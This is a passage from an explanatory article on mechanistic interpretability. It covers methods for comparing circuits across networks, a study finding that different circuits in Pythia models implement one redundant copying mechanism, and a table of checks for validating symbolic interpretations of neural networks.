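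1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 0 if a network's own variants always win (s/n = 2) and 1 if they win half the time (s/n = 1).

Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The method therefore distinguished the planted programs and gave some indication of how similar they were.

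It gave sensible results for ordinary language models too. On the task with John and Mary, other researchers had found that GPT-2 models of different sizes share one mechanism and Pythia models share another. Its average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This approach avoids having to choose among descriptions of the same mechanism, but it has limits. The researchers made variants of a pretrained model by altering components outside a circuit that others had identified, so a mistake in that circuit could affect the score. The comparison also relies on linear maps and may miss nonlinear similarities.

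### Different circuits for the same computation

Many different circuits are less of a problem if they all compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency ranges and a mixed control. They ran an automatic search three times for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

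The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different, but the model seemed to copy both kinds of token in the same way. When the researchers tested the circuits on other frequency ranges, connections found for only one range helped broadly across all of them. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The internal states were also interchangeable between ranges.

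Repeated searches within one frequency range also gave different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time, and when a network has several routes for the same information, small details determine which route remains. Huang and colleagues' separately trained models likewise differed in their connections but gave the same program.

A finding of "no difference" is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorized answer. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that the two rules depended on different ones, and the circuit tests detected the difference. The tests can still miss very small effects, and they didn't cover individual token positions or features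 within a component.

When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components, including those the search had removed. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. It also hid differences between circuits, because so much of the network remained in place.

These results make one part of Méloux and colleagues' finding less worrying, because different circuits may be samples from one redundant mechanism. The experiments don't address the other part, that one network passes the tests for two different algorithms.

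### Checks for a symbolic interpretation

Each check below guards against one way a claim like "this network executes argmax and then select_value" can be wrong.

| Check | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Work out which other meanings of the steps would produce the same training answers | A reasoning shortcut that no amount of similar data would expose |
| Train several networks and compare their steps | An interpretation that holds for only one training run |
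| Use swaps for which the program predicts a new answer | Credit for a swap that had no effect |
| Limit how complex the map can be before fitting it | A map that executes the query itself |
| Repeat the test on an untrained network | A high score that owes nothing to what the network learned |
| Test combinations missing from the data used for training and fitting | Memorized swaps, or a rule that works only on familiar cases |
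| Give rival programs the same test | A test that several incompatible programs can pass |
| Apply the method to networks with planted programs | A method that finds programs that aren't there or misses ones that are |
| Test each circuit on the other's inputs | Mistaking redundant connections for separate mechanisms |

Some of these checks can disprove a claim but not confirm it. If several networks answer perfectly but assign different meanings to a step, the answers don't determine that meaning. If the networks assign the same meaning, the answers may still not determine it, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

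The test of rival programs is the hardest to complete. Méloux and colleagues could check every subset of neurons because their XOR network had only six hidden neurons, and even then they tried just two algorithms. For a table executor, researchers can compare argmax(Area) with a few plausible alternatives, but they can't list every program that might pass.
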